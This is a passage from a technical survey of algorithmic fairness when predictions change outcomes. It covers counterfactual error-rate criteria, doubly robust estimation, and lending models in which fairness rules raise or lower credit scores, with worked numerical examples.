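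Suppose loan officers now use the tool for a kind of affirmative action, raising the approval rate for group 1 applicants with negative predictions from 0.3 to 0.9. The ownership rate among these applicants becomes 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.76. Group 1's NPV falls to 0.24 while group 0's stays at 0.55, and the classifier's accuracy in group 1 falls from 78 to 66 percent.

The other classifier uses a feature unrelated to income, group or home ownership. It makes a positive prediction for 31 percent of applicants, regardless of who they are. Its true and false positive rates are therefore both 0.31 in each group, which satisfies equalized odds even though the classifier is useless as a predictor. Loan officers respond by approving everyone in group 1 with a positive prediction, where they had previously approved 60 percent.

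Out of 10,000 applicants in group 1, the classifier selects 3,085. Before deployment, 785 of those and 1,759 of the rest do not become homeowners, so the false positive rate is 785/2,544 = 0.31. After deployment, only 279 of the selected applicants do not become homeowners, and the rate falls to 279/2,038 = 0.14. The true positive rate rises from 0.31 to 0.35. Neither rate changes in group 0, so equalized odds no longer holds. The prediction has become partly self-fulfilling, since a meaningless feature now predicts home ownership in group 1.

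Mishler and Dalmasso simulate a range of increases in approvals, up to approving almost everyone. They report the largest increases as roughly 0.60 and 0.32 for the two classifiers, but their parameters imply 0.70 and 0.40, though this discrepancy does not affect the argument.

### A broken criterion does not mean a harmed group

In both examples, group 1 gained because the change in decisions gave its members more loans. The table below shows the income classifier under three approval rates for low-income applicants in group 1, including one where lenders stop lending to them.

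| Approval rate | NPV in group 1 | NPV gap from group 0 | Homeowners in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 68% |
| 0.3 (before deployment) | 0.55 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 87% |

Ending the loans produces an NPV gap of 15 points and lowers homeownership in group 1. Extending them produces a gap twice as large but raises homeownership in group 1 from 75 percent to 87 percent, above group 0's 84 percent. A regulator who watched only the NPV gap would object more strongly to extending the loans, even though that policy helped group 1. This happens because the classifier's NPV measures how often a prediction of "will not own a home" comes true, and lenders acted to stop it from coming true.

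### Stating the criteria on potential outcomes

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, proposed replacing the observed outcome in each criterion with the potential outcome under a baseline decision, usually the decision not to intervene. With Y⁰ as that outcome:

- **Counterfactual equalized odds:** among people with the same Y⁰, the prediction is independent of the group (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y⁰).
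- **Counterfactual predictive parity:** among people with the same prediction, Y⁰ is independent of the group (Y⁰ ⊥ A | Ŷ).

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend these criteria too, but misprint the predictive parity condition as Y⁰ ⊥ Ŷ | A, which would require the prediction to carry no information about the outcome within either group.

Both criteria are stable because they depend only on the joint distribution of A, Ŷ and Y⁰, which does not change under A2. They do not depend on the treatment propensity. In the loan example, the income classifier's counterfactual NPV is 0.70 in both groups and its counterfactual PPV is 0.80, whatever the lenders do. The useless classifier's counterfactual false positive rate stays at 0.31. A1 matters mainly because it connects these quantities to recorded data.

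Zezulka and Genin point out that a drawback of this stability is that the criteria don't measure whether a policy makes inequality worse. The counterfactual NPV is 0.70 in all three rows of the table above, but the gap in home ownership varies. Before deployment, the gap is about 10 points in group 0's favor. It widens to 16 points in the first row and reverses to 2.5 points in group 1's favor in the last. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting, before deploying the tool, how such a gap will change.

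Observed outcomes can give the wrong answer even before deployment, which is a separate argument for using potential outcomes. Coston and colleagues imagine teachers who use a model to decide which students need a tutor. A positive prediction means that a student will fail, and a tutor guarantees a pass. Sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. In a group of 100 boys and 100 girls, 40 of each would fail without help, and 20 of those boys get a tutor. A model that perfectly identifies who needs help flags 40 boys and 40 girls. But 80 boys pass, including 20 whom the model flagged, so its observed false positive rate is 25 percent for boys and zero for girls, even though it made no mistakes about who needed help.

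Equalizing the observed error rates of such a model can make it less fair. In simulated data, Coston and colleagues gave two groups the same risk without treatment and made treatment equally effective in both, but treated 71 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. The original scores had equal counterfactual error rates. After a standard method equalized the observed error rates, the counterfactual false negative rate was 0.58 in the group treated more often and 0.64 in the other, so the adjusted scores missed a larger share of the people at risk in the group that was already treated less.

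Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, show how the damage grows with the effectiveness of the treatment. Their predictor flags 80 percent of students who fail and 10 percent of those who pass, in both groups, so it satisfies observed equalized odds. Students whom a tutor rescued count as passes, and the predictor treats them accordingly. If a share q of the students who need a tutor had one, and tutoring works with probability s, the predictor flags a share

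0.8 − 0.7 · q · s

of the students who need a tutor. In the simulation q is 0.6 in the minority group and 0.4 in the majority. With fully effective tutoring, the predictor finds 38 percent of the minority students who need help and 52 percent of the majority students. If the school assigned tutors exactly as the predictor suggests, the share of needy minority students with a tutor would fall from 60 to 38 percent.

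### A different kind of counterfactual

"Counterfactual fairness" usually refers to a different criterion, proposed by Matt Kusner and colleagues in 2017, under which a decision is fair if the person would have received the same decision had she belonged to a different group. The criteria above keep her group fixed and consider what would happen to her under a different decision. The name is sometimes used for these criteria too. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), for example, is about error rates defined on Y⁰.

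*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) sorts causal definitions of fairness into these two families. Hypothetically changing a person's group also means changing whatever her group membership has influenced, such as her schooling and test scores, so the analyst needs a causal model of those influences. In one of the paper's simulated examples, where a college bases admissions on race and test score, Kusner's criterion forces the college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

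Coston and colleagues also think it is a poor guide to who should get help. A girl may be likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the school treats her as though she had been a boy all along, it may conclude that she needs no tutor.

### Estimating an outcome that nobody recorded

To check a criterion on Y⁰, an analyst has to estimate Y⁰ for people who received the treatment. This requires A1 and two further conditions. Ignorability says that, among people with the same recorded features, the decision is unrelated to Y⁰. Positivity says that everyone had some chance of going untreated. Then

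P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | X, T = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0)

where X includes the group. The first step uses ignorability and the second uses A1. Positivity ensures that there are untreated people to learn from. Call the result μ₀(X). The counterfactual false positive rate in group a is then

E[Ŷ · (1 − μ₀(X)) | A = a] / E[1 − μ₀(X) | A = a]

In the loan example, 30 percent of low-income applicants without loans become homeowners, both before and after deployment. The lender can therefore estimate this rate from either period's data.

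Comparing error rates only among untreated people would not be enough, because they may differ from everyone else. Both Coston and colleagues and Mishler and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which replaces each person's unknown Y⁰ with

φ = μ₀(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] · (Y − μ₀(X))

The first term is a model's estimate. The second corrects it using the untreated people, each weighted to represent similar people who were treated. For example, suppose 90 percent of low-income applicants in group 1 get loans, and the outcome model wrongly estimates μ₀ as 0.5 for this group. Outcomes for the 10 percent without loans average 0.2 below the model's estimate, and each of these applicants counts ten times. The correction is 0.1 × 10 × (−0.2) = −0.2, which brings the estimate to the true value of 0.3.

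If the outcome model is right and the propensity model is wrong, the correction averages zero and the estimate is again 0.3. If both models are wrong and the lender assumes an approval rate of 0.8, the estimate is 0.4. The method therefore needs only one of the two models to be right. In large samples, its error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so the estimate can be precise even when each model's error shrinks slowly as data accumulates.

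Mishler and colleagues use these estimates to adjust an existing classifier. For each of the four combinations of group and original prediction, they choose the probability that the new prediction is positive. The expected number of errors and the gaps in counterfactual error rates are linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the most accurate rule that keeps the gaps within a chosen limit.

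They tried this on the COMPAS data, treating release within three days of arrest as the baseline decision. Among defendants who would not reoffend if released, the estimated false positive rate was 43 percent for Black defendants and 24 percent for White defendants. With a limit of 5 points, the adjusted rates were 39 and 42 percent. The false negative rate rose from 30 to 36 percent for Black defendants and fell from 53 to 41 percent for White defendants. Overall error rose from 36 to 39 percent. The rule achieved this partly by randomly changing 23 percent of low-risk ratings for White defendants to high-risk and 9 percent of high-risk ratings for Black defendants to low-risk. Because these changes depend on race, a decision maker who may not use race could not apply the rule.

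Nilforoshan and colleagues object more broadly to counterfactual equalized odds as a goal. They prove that, for almost every population and any decision policy that satisfies it, there is another policy with the same budget that every decision maker in a large class would prefer. In their admissions example, the college could have both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. The theorem concerns decisions, whereas Mishler and colleagues constrain only predictions. A similar theorem holds for ordinary equalized odds, so the objection applies to equalizing error rates in general and is no reason to go back to observed outcomes.

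Evidence from real decisions more strongly supports evaluating models on estimates of what would have happened without intervention. Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate a family. They trained two models to predict another referral within six months, one using all cases and the other predicting the risk without an investigation. Judged by observed outcomes, the second model looked poorly calibrated by race, because staff were more likely to investigate Black families and investigation lowers risk. Doubly robust estimates of outcomes without investigation showed that it was well calibrated for both Black and White families.

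Those estimates rest on the same assumptions as the model, so the researchers looked for outside evidence. At the current rate of investigation, the model of uninvestigated risk would have flagged 73 percent of the cases in which authorities later removed a child from home, while the ordinary model would have flagged only slightly more than half. This supports the ranking of the two models but doesn't directly test whether either is fair.

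*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) uses the same approach, applying doubly robust estimates of Y⁰ to search for patient subgroups, including ones not specified in advance, for whom a clinical risk model performs differently. Neher and Wolfson note that effective treatment can make a sound model appear to overestimate risk.

### Unrecorded causes and missing comparisons

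Ignorability fails when decision makers know something relevant that the data do not contain. Suppose half of the low-income applicants in the loan example have savings. Without a loan, savers become homeowners with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.1, which still averages 0.3. Loan officers ask about savings but don't record them, and approve 50 percent of savers and 10 percent of the others. Savers are then a minority of the applicants without loans, and only 24 percent of those applicants become homeowners. The lender therefore estimates a counterfactual NPV of 0.76 in both groups, when the true value is 0.70.

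After deployment, loan officers approve 90 percent of group 1's low-income applicants regardless of savings. Those left without loans are now representative of the group's low-income applicants, and the estimate for group 1 drops to the correct 0.70. Group 0's estimate is still 0.76. The estimates now differ by 6 points, although the two groups' true values are equal and have not changed. The criterion is stable under A2, but its estimate is not stable when a cause is unrecorded.

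No test on the recorded data can rule this out. Coston and colleagues argue that ignorability is plausible for the hotline because its records contain most of what the call screeners see. The COMPAS analysis had only gender, age, prior crimes and charge severity, and Mishler and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS from it.

An analyst can instead report a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives such ranges from an assumed limit on how much outcomes can differ between selected and unselected people with the same recorded features. In the savings example, the lender might assume that borrowers' chance of owning a home without the loan is between 0 and 0.2 higher than that of similar non-borrowers. Before deployment, the counterfactual NPV would then lie between 0.70 and 0.76, a range that includes the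 true value. But if a range is wider than the gap a regulator cares about, the analyst cannot tell from it whether the classifier is fair.

Positivity fails for people whom decision makers always treat. At the top of the range that Mishler and Dalmasso simulate, lenders approve all but about 2 in 10,000 low-income applicants in group 1. That leaves almost no one whose Y⁰ is observed, and each of those few would count more than 4,000 times in the doubly robust formula. In the hotline data, Mishler and colleagues removed the roughly 20 percent of cases that staff were almost certain to investigate. They argue that nobody needs a risk score for those cases, and their results barely changed when they kept those cases in. Still, a fairness estimate from the filtered data applies only to the other 80 percent or so.

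This problem is most extreme when a lender follows its classifier exactly. Everyone above the cutoff gets a loan and nobody below it does, so the lender never observes Y⁰ (the outcome without a loan) for the first group or Y¹ (the outcome with a loan) for the second. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) notes that an earlier doubly robust method for changing populations cannot handle decisions made by a threshold.

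### Choosing the baseline decision

"No intervention" is a natural baseline in medicine or child welfare, but it often makes no sense in lending, because nobody can default on a loan they never received. If Y is default, Y⁰ is zero for everyone, so counterfactual equalized odds only requires equal selection rates, which is demographic parity. A lender interested in repayment has to use Y¹, the outcome if the applicant gets the loan. The same applies to an employer predicting how long a worker will stay. Nilforoshan and colleagues and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) both define their criteria on the outcome under a positive decision.

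The lender's original table, with its 100 rejected applicants who "would repay", was already a table of Y¹. Approving different people does not change who would repay if approved, so under A1 and A2 this mechanism does not affect the criteria in that table. Approving different people does change whose repayment the lender can record, but that is a separate problem. The mechanism applies to outcomes that everyone has, such as whether they own a home, and to decisions about the terms of a loan. To get a stable criterion, a bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk would have to define the outcome as repayment at some standard rate.

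Whether a classifier looks fair can depend on which baseline is used. Suppose the loan multiplies the odds of home ownership by 10 in group 0 but only by 5 in group 1. The income classifier's NPV on Y⁰ is still 0.70 in both groups, but on Y¹ it is 0.19 in group 0 and 0.32 in group 1. Its negative predictions are therefore equally reliable for both groups when they concern outcomes without a loan, but less reliable for group 0 when they concern outcomes with one. We can't determine from the data which of these comparisons matters.

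Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, use another baseline, the outcome people would have if the institution kept deciding as before instead of deploying the tool. In the loan example, this gives the original NPV of 0.55. An ordinary fairness check on training data is in effect a check against this baseline, which is why it is a poor guide to outcomes once decisions change. Boeken and colleagues show that recovering the baseline after deployment requires either an experiment that randomizes deployment or further assumptions, such as that the variables measured both with and without the tool account for its whole effect on the outcome.

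### When the applicants change as well

Mishler and Dalmasso conclude that concept shift alone has no effect on counterfactual criteria. That holds for concept shift caused by decisions, which is the only kind A2 permits. But a recession can also cause concept shift, by lowering the chance that an applicant with a given file would repay if she got the loan. This changes Y¹, and can stop a classifier from meeting a criterion defined on it.

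Changes in features have the same effect. The earlier results about which criteria still hold under which shifts apply unchanged when Y¹ replaces Y. The fall in group b's true positive rate in the covariate-shift example was already a failure of equal opportunity on a potential outcome.

A2 is most plausible for a single round of decisions about people who have not had time to react. If a lender approves a borrower who defaults this year, that borrower will apply next year with a worse credit file, so the lender's decisions can eventually make A2 false.

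## Lending: loans that raise or lower later credit scores

Repaying a loan usually raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting usually lowers it, so a lender's decisions change the features of the applicants it sees later. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how this affects a disadvantaged group when the lender must meet a fairness criterion. They proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise the group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that either can lower it in cases where a lender interested only in profit would not.

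### Two break-even points

In their model, each applicant has a score x and would repay a loan with probability ρ, which rises with the score. The lender earns a profit on a repaid loan and takes a loss on a default. If the loss is L times the profit, then in units of that profit,

lender's expected profit = ρ − L · (1 − ρ)

In the paper's simulation, repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150, so

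expected score change = 75ρ − 150 · (1 − ρ)

The borrower's score rises on average if the repayment probability ρ is above 2/3. The lender makes money if ρ is above L/(L + 1), which is 4/5 when L is 4 and 10/11 when L is 10. An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.75 would gain points on average from a loan, but neither lender would want to make it.

Rejected applicants keep their scores. The change in a group's mean score is therefore

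mean score change = Σₓ P(X = x | A = a) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

where τ(x) is the share of applicants with score x who get a loan, and Δ(x) is their expected score change.

Liu and colleagues plot this quantity against the share of the group that gets loans, and call the result the outcome curve. The lender starts with the highest scores and works down. The curve rises while the next borrower's repayment probability is above 2/3, peaks when it reaches 2/3, and then falls. If the lender continues far enough down the scores, the score losses outweigh the earlier gains and the group's mean score declines, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. Relative harm means that the group does worse than it would have under profit maximization, even if its mean score rises.

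### What each rule does to the mean score

For a worked example, take a smaller, disadvantaged group of 1,000 applicants and a larger group of 9,000, with these repayment probabilities:

| Chance of repaying | Expected score change | Lender's profit, L = 4 | Lender's profit, L = 10 | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +63.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 200 | 5,400 |
| 0.85 | +41.25 | 0.25 | −0.65 | 100 | 1,800 |
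| 0.70 | +7.50 | −0.50 | −2.30 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.40 | −60.00 | −2.00 | −5.60 | 600 | 900 |

The lender picks the most profitable policy that its rule allows:

| Loss on default | Rule | Larger group accepted | Smaller group accepted | Smaller group's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × profit | Profit only | 80% | 30% | +16.9 |
| 4 × profit | Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −6.4 |
| 4 × profit | Equal opportunity | 60% | 52% | +10.5 |
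| 10 × profit | Profit only | 60% | 20% | +12.8 |
| 10 × profit | Demographic parity | 40% | 40% | +17.6 |
| 10 × profit | Equal opportunity | 53% | 40% | +17.6 |

**Profit maximization** causes no average decline in either case. The lender's break-even point is above the borrower's, so everyone the lender accepts can expect to gain points. Liu and colleagues prove this assuming that any loan profitable to the lender also raises the borrower's expected score. Their reason for the assumption is that a lender loses the whole amount on a default but earns only interest on a repaid loan.

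That seems reasonable for an ordinary unsecured loan, but it depends on the terms. If interest or collateral were high enough that a lender lost only as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, it would lend to anyone with a repayment probability above 1/2. Borrowers with probabilities between 1/2 and 2/3 would then lose points on average, so maximizing profit could lower a group's mean score.

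**Demographic parity** lowers the smaller group's mean score at the 4-to-1 ratio because most of the lender's profit comes from the larger group. Suppose the lender accepts 60 percent of both groups and considers raising that to 80 percent. It would make 1,800 more loans in the larger group, for a profit of 450, and 200 more in the smaller group, for a loss of 400. The lender makes the change because it gains 50 overall, although those 200 borrowers would lose 60 points on average. The smaller group's mean score starts to decline once the lender accepts more than about 69 percent of the group.

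At the 10-to-1 ratio, the lender is more cautious with both groups. Raising the approval rate from 40 to 60 percent would earn 810 in the larger group but lose 1,120 in the smaller one, so the lender stops at 40 percent. That rate is the peak of the smaller group's outcome curve, and the group does better than under profit maximization.

Liu and colleagues derive a general version of this calculation. With many closely spaced scores, a lender bound by demographic parity keeps lending until its expected profit on the last borrower accepted in each group, weighted by group size, adds up to zero. For the profit formula above, this means

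g_a · ρ_a + g_b · ρ_b = L / (L + 1)

where g is a group's share of the population and ρ is the repayment probability of the last person accepted. Suppose the groups make up 82 and 18 percent of the population and L is 4. If the lender raises its cutoff in the larger group from 0.80 to 0.85, it will lower the cutoff in the smaller group to about 0.57. The smaller a group is, the further below the break-even point the lender is willing to go.

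**Equal opportunity** falls between the other two rules at the 4-to-1 ratio. It has no general advantage over demographic parity, since Liu and colleagues found that each criterion causes harm in some settings where the other brings improvement. They also showed that if the groups' score distributions have the same shape but different means, and a few other conditions hold, then for some group sizes demographic parity lowers the disadvantaged group's mean score while equal opportunity raises it.

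### When equal opportunity means fewer loans

Equal opportunity can also make a lender accept fewer disadvantaged applicants than it would to maximize profit. This happens when a profit-maximizing lender would accept a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group overall, but a larger share of its qualified members.

Suppose 40 percent of the smaller group would repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.05. In the larger group, half would repay with probability 0.95 and half with probability 0.6. A lender with L = 4 accepts only the people at 0.95, who make up 40 percent of the smaller group and 50 percent of the larger. Its true positive rate is 0.93 in the smaller group, where almost everyone who would repay is at 0.95, but only 0.61 in the larger group.

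The lender could equalize these rates by granting about 3,650 loss-making loans in the larger group, but refusing about 135 profitable ones in the smaller group costs less. The smaller group's acceptance rate then falls from 40 to 26 percent, and its mean score rises by 16.9 points instead of 25.5. Liu and colleagues attribute this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

### Rejection and the value of a loan

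In the model, rejection does not lower an applicant's credit score. Liu and colleagues note that a denied application can lower a real score, though by much less than a default. They argue that the model still reflects the harm of wrongful rejection as a growing gap between the groups. They also show how to add a direct effect of rejection, and their results still hold as long as profit maximization causes no decline.

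In the worked example with L = 4, the profit-maximizing lender rejects 70 percent of the smaller group. If each rejection lowered the applicant's score by more than about 24 points, this lender would also reduce the group's mean score. Demographic parity would be better for the group's mean score only if each rejection lowered the applicant's score by more than about 46 points. A credit inquiry is unlikely to lower a score that much, but being unable to buy a car or finish a training course could reduce someone's chance of repaying later loans by more than an inquiry does.

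A mean score also leaves out what borrowers do with the money. Under demographic parity, the lender makes 500 more loans in the smaller group than under profit maximization. About 230 of those borrowers repay and 270 default. The group's mean score falls, but many borrowers get a loan they can afford and would not otherwise have received.

### A simulation with credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues ran their model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which the US Federal Reserve had published in a 2007 report to Congress. Researchers usually call this the FICO data, after the best-known American credit score, but the scores are TransUnion's TransRisk scores, which range from 300 to 850. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. For each racial group, the data include the distribution of scores and the default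 rate at each score.

The simulation compared Black and non-Hispanic white people, who made up 18 and 82 percent of the population. When the lender's loss on a default was 4 times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximization raised it by similar amounts. When the loss was 10 times the profit, none of the three rules lowered it.

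The loans and score changes in this study were simulated from historical scores. The simulation assumed the gain of 75 points and the penalty of 150. The default rates describe how people handled their existing accounts, so the simulation also assumed that they would have handled a new loan equally well. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating Eutopia* that static credit data cannot show how people respond to different lending policies, because the data are collected at one point in time under one policy and do not follow people through repeated applications.

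The result depends heavily on the assumed score changes. In the worked example with L = 4, demographic parity lowers the smaller group's mean score by 6.4 points. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 100 points instead of 150, the same loans would raise the group's mean by 8.4 points. The simulation shows that demographic parity can lower scores under plausible numbers, but it is weak evidence that parity would lower them for any particular lender.

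Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximizing lender who systematically underestimates a group's scores will accept too few of its members. More lending is then more likely to help the group, so a fairness criterion improves its outcome in more cases than it would if the scores were accurate.

They also suggest dropping the criteria and choosing the policy that most raises the disadvantaged group's mean score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example with L = 4, such a lender would accept 40 percent of the smaller group, which would raise the group's mean score by 17.6 points and cost the lender the profit on 50 repaid loans. Demographic parity costs 17 times as much and lowers the mean score. But the lender can find the better policy only if it knows how scores respond to loans, which the 2003 data do not show.

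### Falling scores and broken criteria

So far we have considered whether a group's scores fall. That does not determine whether a frozen classifier still meets its fairness criterion.

Suppose a lender accepts 400 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity. In the first group 90 percent of borrowers repay, and in the second 70 percent. The defaulters' scores fall below the cutoff, and no one else's score crosses it. When the same people apply again, the lender accepts 36 percent of the first group (360 people) and 28 percent of the second (280 people). Demographic parity now fails, even though the lender applies the same rule to the same people.

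With a gain of 75 points for repaying and a penalty of 150 for defaulting, the mean score has nevertheless risen by 21 points in one group and 3 in the other. If only 60 percent of borrowers in each group had repaid, both mean scores would have fallen by 6 points. Both acceptance rates would have dropped to 24 percent, so demographic parity would still hold.

In the model, the chance of repaying at a given score never changes, so lending causes covariate shift rather than the concept shift in the home-ownership example. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the model is easy to restate as performative prediction.

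The lender can restore the criterion by choosing new cutoffs each round, but this does not necessarily stop the groups from drifting apart.

### Repeated lending

Liu and colleagues chose to study a single round because, they reason, an institution usually knows when it will next review its system, and over longer periods economic conditions may matter more than its lending decisions. In *ML-fairness-gym*, Srinivasan (2020) describes a study with Alexander D'Amour and others that extended the model to 100 rounds, using simulated groups with different starting scores. One simulated bank maximized profit, and another maximized profit subject to equal opportunity in every round.

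The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group, so its members received significantly more loans. More of them also defaulted, and the gap in credit scores became wider than under the profit-maximizing bank. Srinivasan concludes that whether the disadvantaged group was better off depends on whether one looks at loans or scores. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024), which uses the same kind of simulation, reports loans and score distributions separately, along with the true positive rate over the whole period.

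That last measure matters because equal true positive rates in every round do not guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose each group has 100 qualified applicants in the first round, and the bank accepts 80 percent of them. In the second round, one group still has 100 qualified applicants but the other has only 50, and the bank accepts 50 percent of those in each group. Over both rounds, the bank has accepted 65 percent of qualified applicants in the first group and 70 percent in the second. An auditor who checked each round separately would miss this gap of 5 percentage points. Srinivasan calls this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

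Other long-run models give more favorable results. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), which also starts from the FICO data, both groups improve under equal opportunity and reach a good long-run state. Demographic parity has the same effect after temporarily harming the advantaged group. The model requires the two groups' score distributions to have the same shape, but the real distributions have different shapes.

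Palit and colleagues simulated repeated lending with wealth in place of credit scores. A lender trained for equal opportunity met that criterion early, after which the constraint stopped affecting its decisions and it acted much like a profit maximizer. A lender trained to reduce the wealth gap closed it and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. However, defaulting does not reduce a borrower's wealth in this simulation, so additional lending can never make anyone poorer. This leaves out the harm from default behind Liu and colleagues' warning about demographic parity, and probably makes generous lending look better than it is.

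### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

A lender choosing a policy usually looks at the trade-off between profit and fairness in existing data. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether that trade-off survives deployment. They consider a family of policies, each of which minimizes

(1 − λ) · (lender's loss) + λ · (unfairness)

on the data available before deployment. The fairness weight λ runs from 0, where only the lender's loss counts, to 1. They then let each policy change the applicants' scores and measure its loss and unfairness on the population it has produced. A fairer policy dominates a less fair one if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one.

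The study uses two measures of unfairness. The Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the burden on the worse-off group, such as its rejection rate. The egalitarian measure is the difference between the two groups' burdens. When the burden is the rejection rate, an egalitarian measure of zero means that both groups have the same rejection rate, which is demographic parity.

Their Theorem 5.2 says that, under certain conditions, every fairness weight below some positive level is dominated by a higher one. A lender that ignored fairness, or gave it very little weight, would then have done no better for itself or for applicants than it could have done with a fairer policy, and worse on at least one count. For the Rawlsian measure, the conditions are:

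- A disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point must, on average, be cheaper for the lender in the next round if it accepts them now than if it rejects them.
- If the burden counts only rejections of people who would have repaid, a rejection must not lower an applicant's score more than a default does.

The egalitarian measure requires two more conditions. First, the lender must gain more on disadvantaged applicants than it loses on advantaged ones, because equalizing the groups can mean accepting fewer people from the advantaged group. Second, the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged group after deployment, since this could open a gap in the opposite direction.

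To see why the result holds, consider a lender with L = 4 and an applicant whose repayment probability is 0.8, exactly the lender's break-even point. The first loan has an expected profit of zero. Suppose that repaying it would raise the applicant's repayment probability to 0.85, which would give a second loan an expected profit of 0.25. If the applicant defaults instead, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing further. The applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying the first loan, so accepting them is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to the lender in the next round, while rejecting them is worth nothing.

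The argument applies to anyone near the break-even point, whichever group they belong to. A lender that planned one round ahead would make some of these loans even if it had no interest in fairness. The theorem compares only policies that were optimal on the old data, so part of the effect credited to fairness comes from correcting the lender's short-sightedness. The lender benefits from a borrower's improved score only if the borrower comes back, and the borrower might take the next loan from a competitor.

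### Results on the FICO data

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the theory by drawing 500,000 simulated applicants from the FICO data, 88 percent of them white and 12 percent Black. The lender lost 5 times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. A default cost the borrower 150 points and a rejection cost 50. They varied the gain from repaying:

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights dominated | Cutoff for Black applicants at that level |
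|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

When the lender gave no weight to fairness, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. These results use the Rawlsian measure, which left the cutoff for white applicants unchanged. The more a borrower benefits from repaying, the more weight a lender can give to fairness without increasing the loss in the next round.

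The result was different under the egalitarian measure. In the run with a gain of 75 points, the lender raised the cutoff for white applicants from around 600 to 700 as the fairness weight approached 0.4. Because white applicants were the large majority, the lender lost more by rejecting them than it gained from Black borrowers, so its loss in the next round was lowest when it ignored fairness. The business case for fairness therefore depends on how fairness is defined, and it is weaker for the definition that corresponds to demographic parity.

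The comparison includes only the lender's loss on returning applicants, not what the fairer policy cost in the first round. That cost is negligible for a cutoff just below the break-even point, but it may not be for one 75 or 100 points lower. Like Liu and colleagues, Valdrighi and colleagues studied only one round of score changes. Both studies also allow different cutoffs for different groups, which the law may forbid in lending.

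A lender can reject fewer applicants without improving borrowers' scores. Repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, so loans raise scores on average only when the probability of repayment is above 2/3. This lender breaks even at 5/6, so it can lower its cutoff somewhat and still help the new borrowers. If it goes below 2/3, the additional borrowers lose points on average, though they may still lose less than the 50 points they would lose if rejected in this simulation.

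### Accuracy can improve because applicants got worse

The lender's loss in the FICO table counts only money made or lost on loans. Many developers instead measure accuracy, which also counts rejecting someone who would have repaid as an error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a policy can score better on accuracy by harming borrowers.

Suppose 100 applicants each have a repayment probability of 0.5. Whether a lender accepts or rejects them all, it can expect to be wrong about 50. Suppose it accepts them all, and that borrowers who repay keep the same repayment probability while those who default drop to 0.1. If 50 default, as expected, the lender can reject them in the next round and expect to be wrong about only 5 of them, plus 25 of the 50 who repaid. Its expected errors have fallen from 50 to 30 because half the applicants have become much less likely to repay. The average repayment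 probability across all 100 has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3.

The researchers reproduced this effect on the FICO data by assuming that a default lowers a credit score by 150 points and that nothing can raise a score. As the fairness weight rose, the lender accepted more Black applicants who were likely to default, and Black applicants' average repayment probability fell. The lender's accuracy nevertheless improved, so small fairness weights looked like a mistake by that measure. When the researchers instead measured profit and loss on loans, no fairness weight gave the lender a better result than zero.

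Some fairness measures can also improve while a group's prospects get worse. If a measure defines the burden on a group as the number of rejected people who would have repaid, and rejection badly damages people's prospects, the lender can reduce that burden by rejecting more of the group. Those people become less likely to repay, so fewer of them count as wrongly rejected. A lender or regulator who tracks accuracy and error rates after deployment therefore also needs to track repayment probabilities.

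### The long-run cost of fairness

In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) use Liu and colleagues' model but define fairness differently. They require the two groups' mean scores after lending to differ by at most α. Their price of fairness is the largest share of profit that a lender could lose in any population by meeting this requirement.

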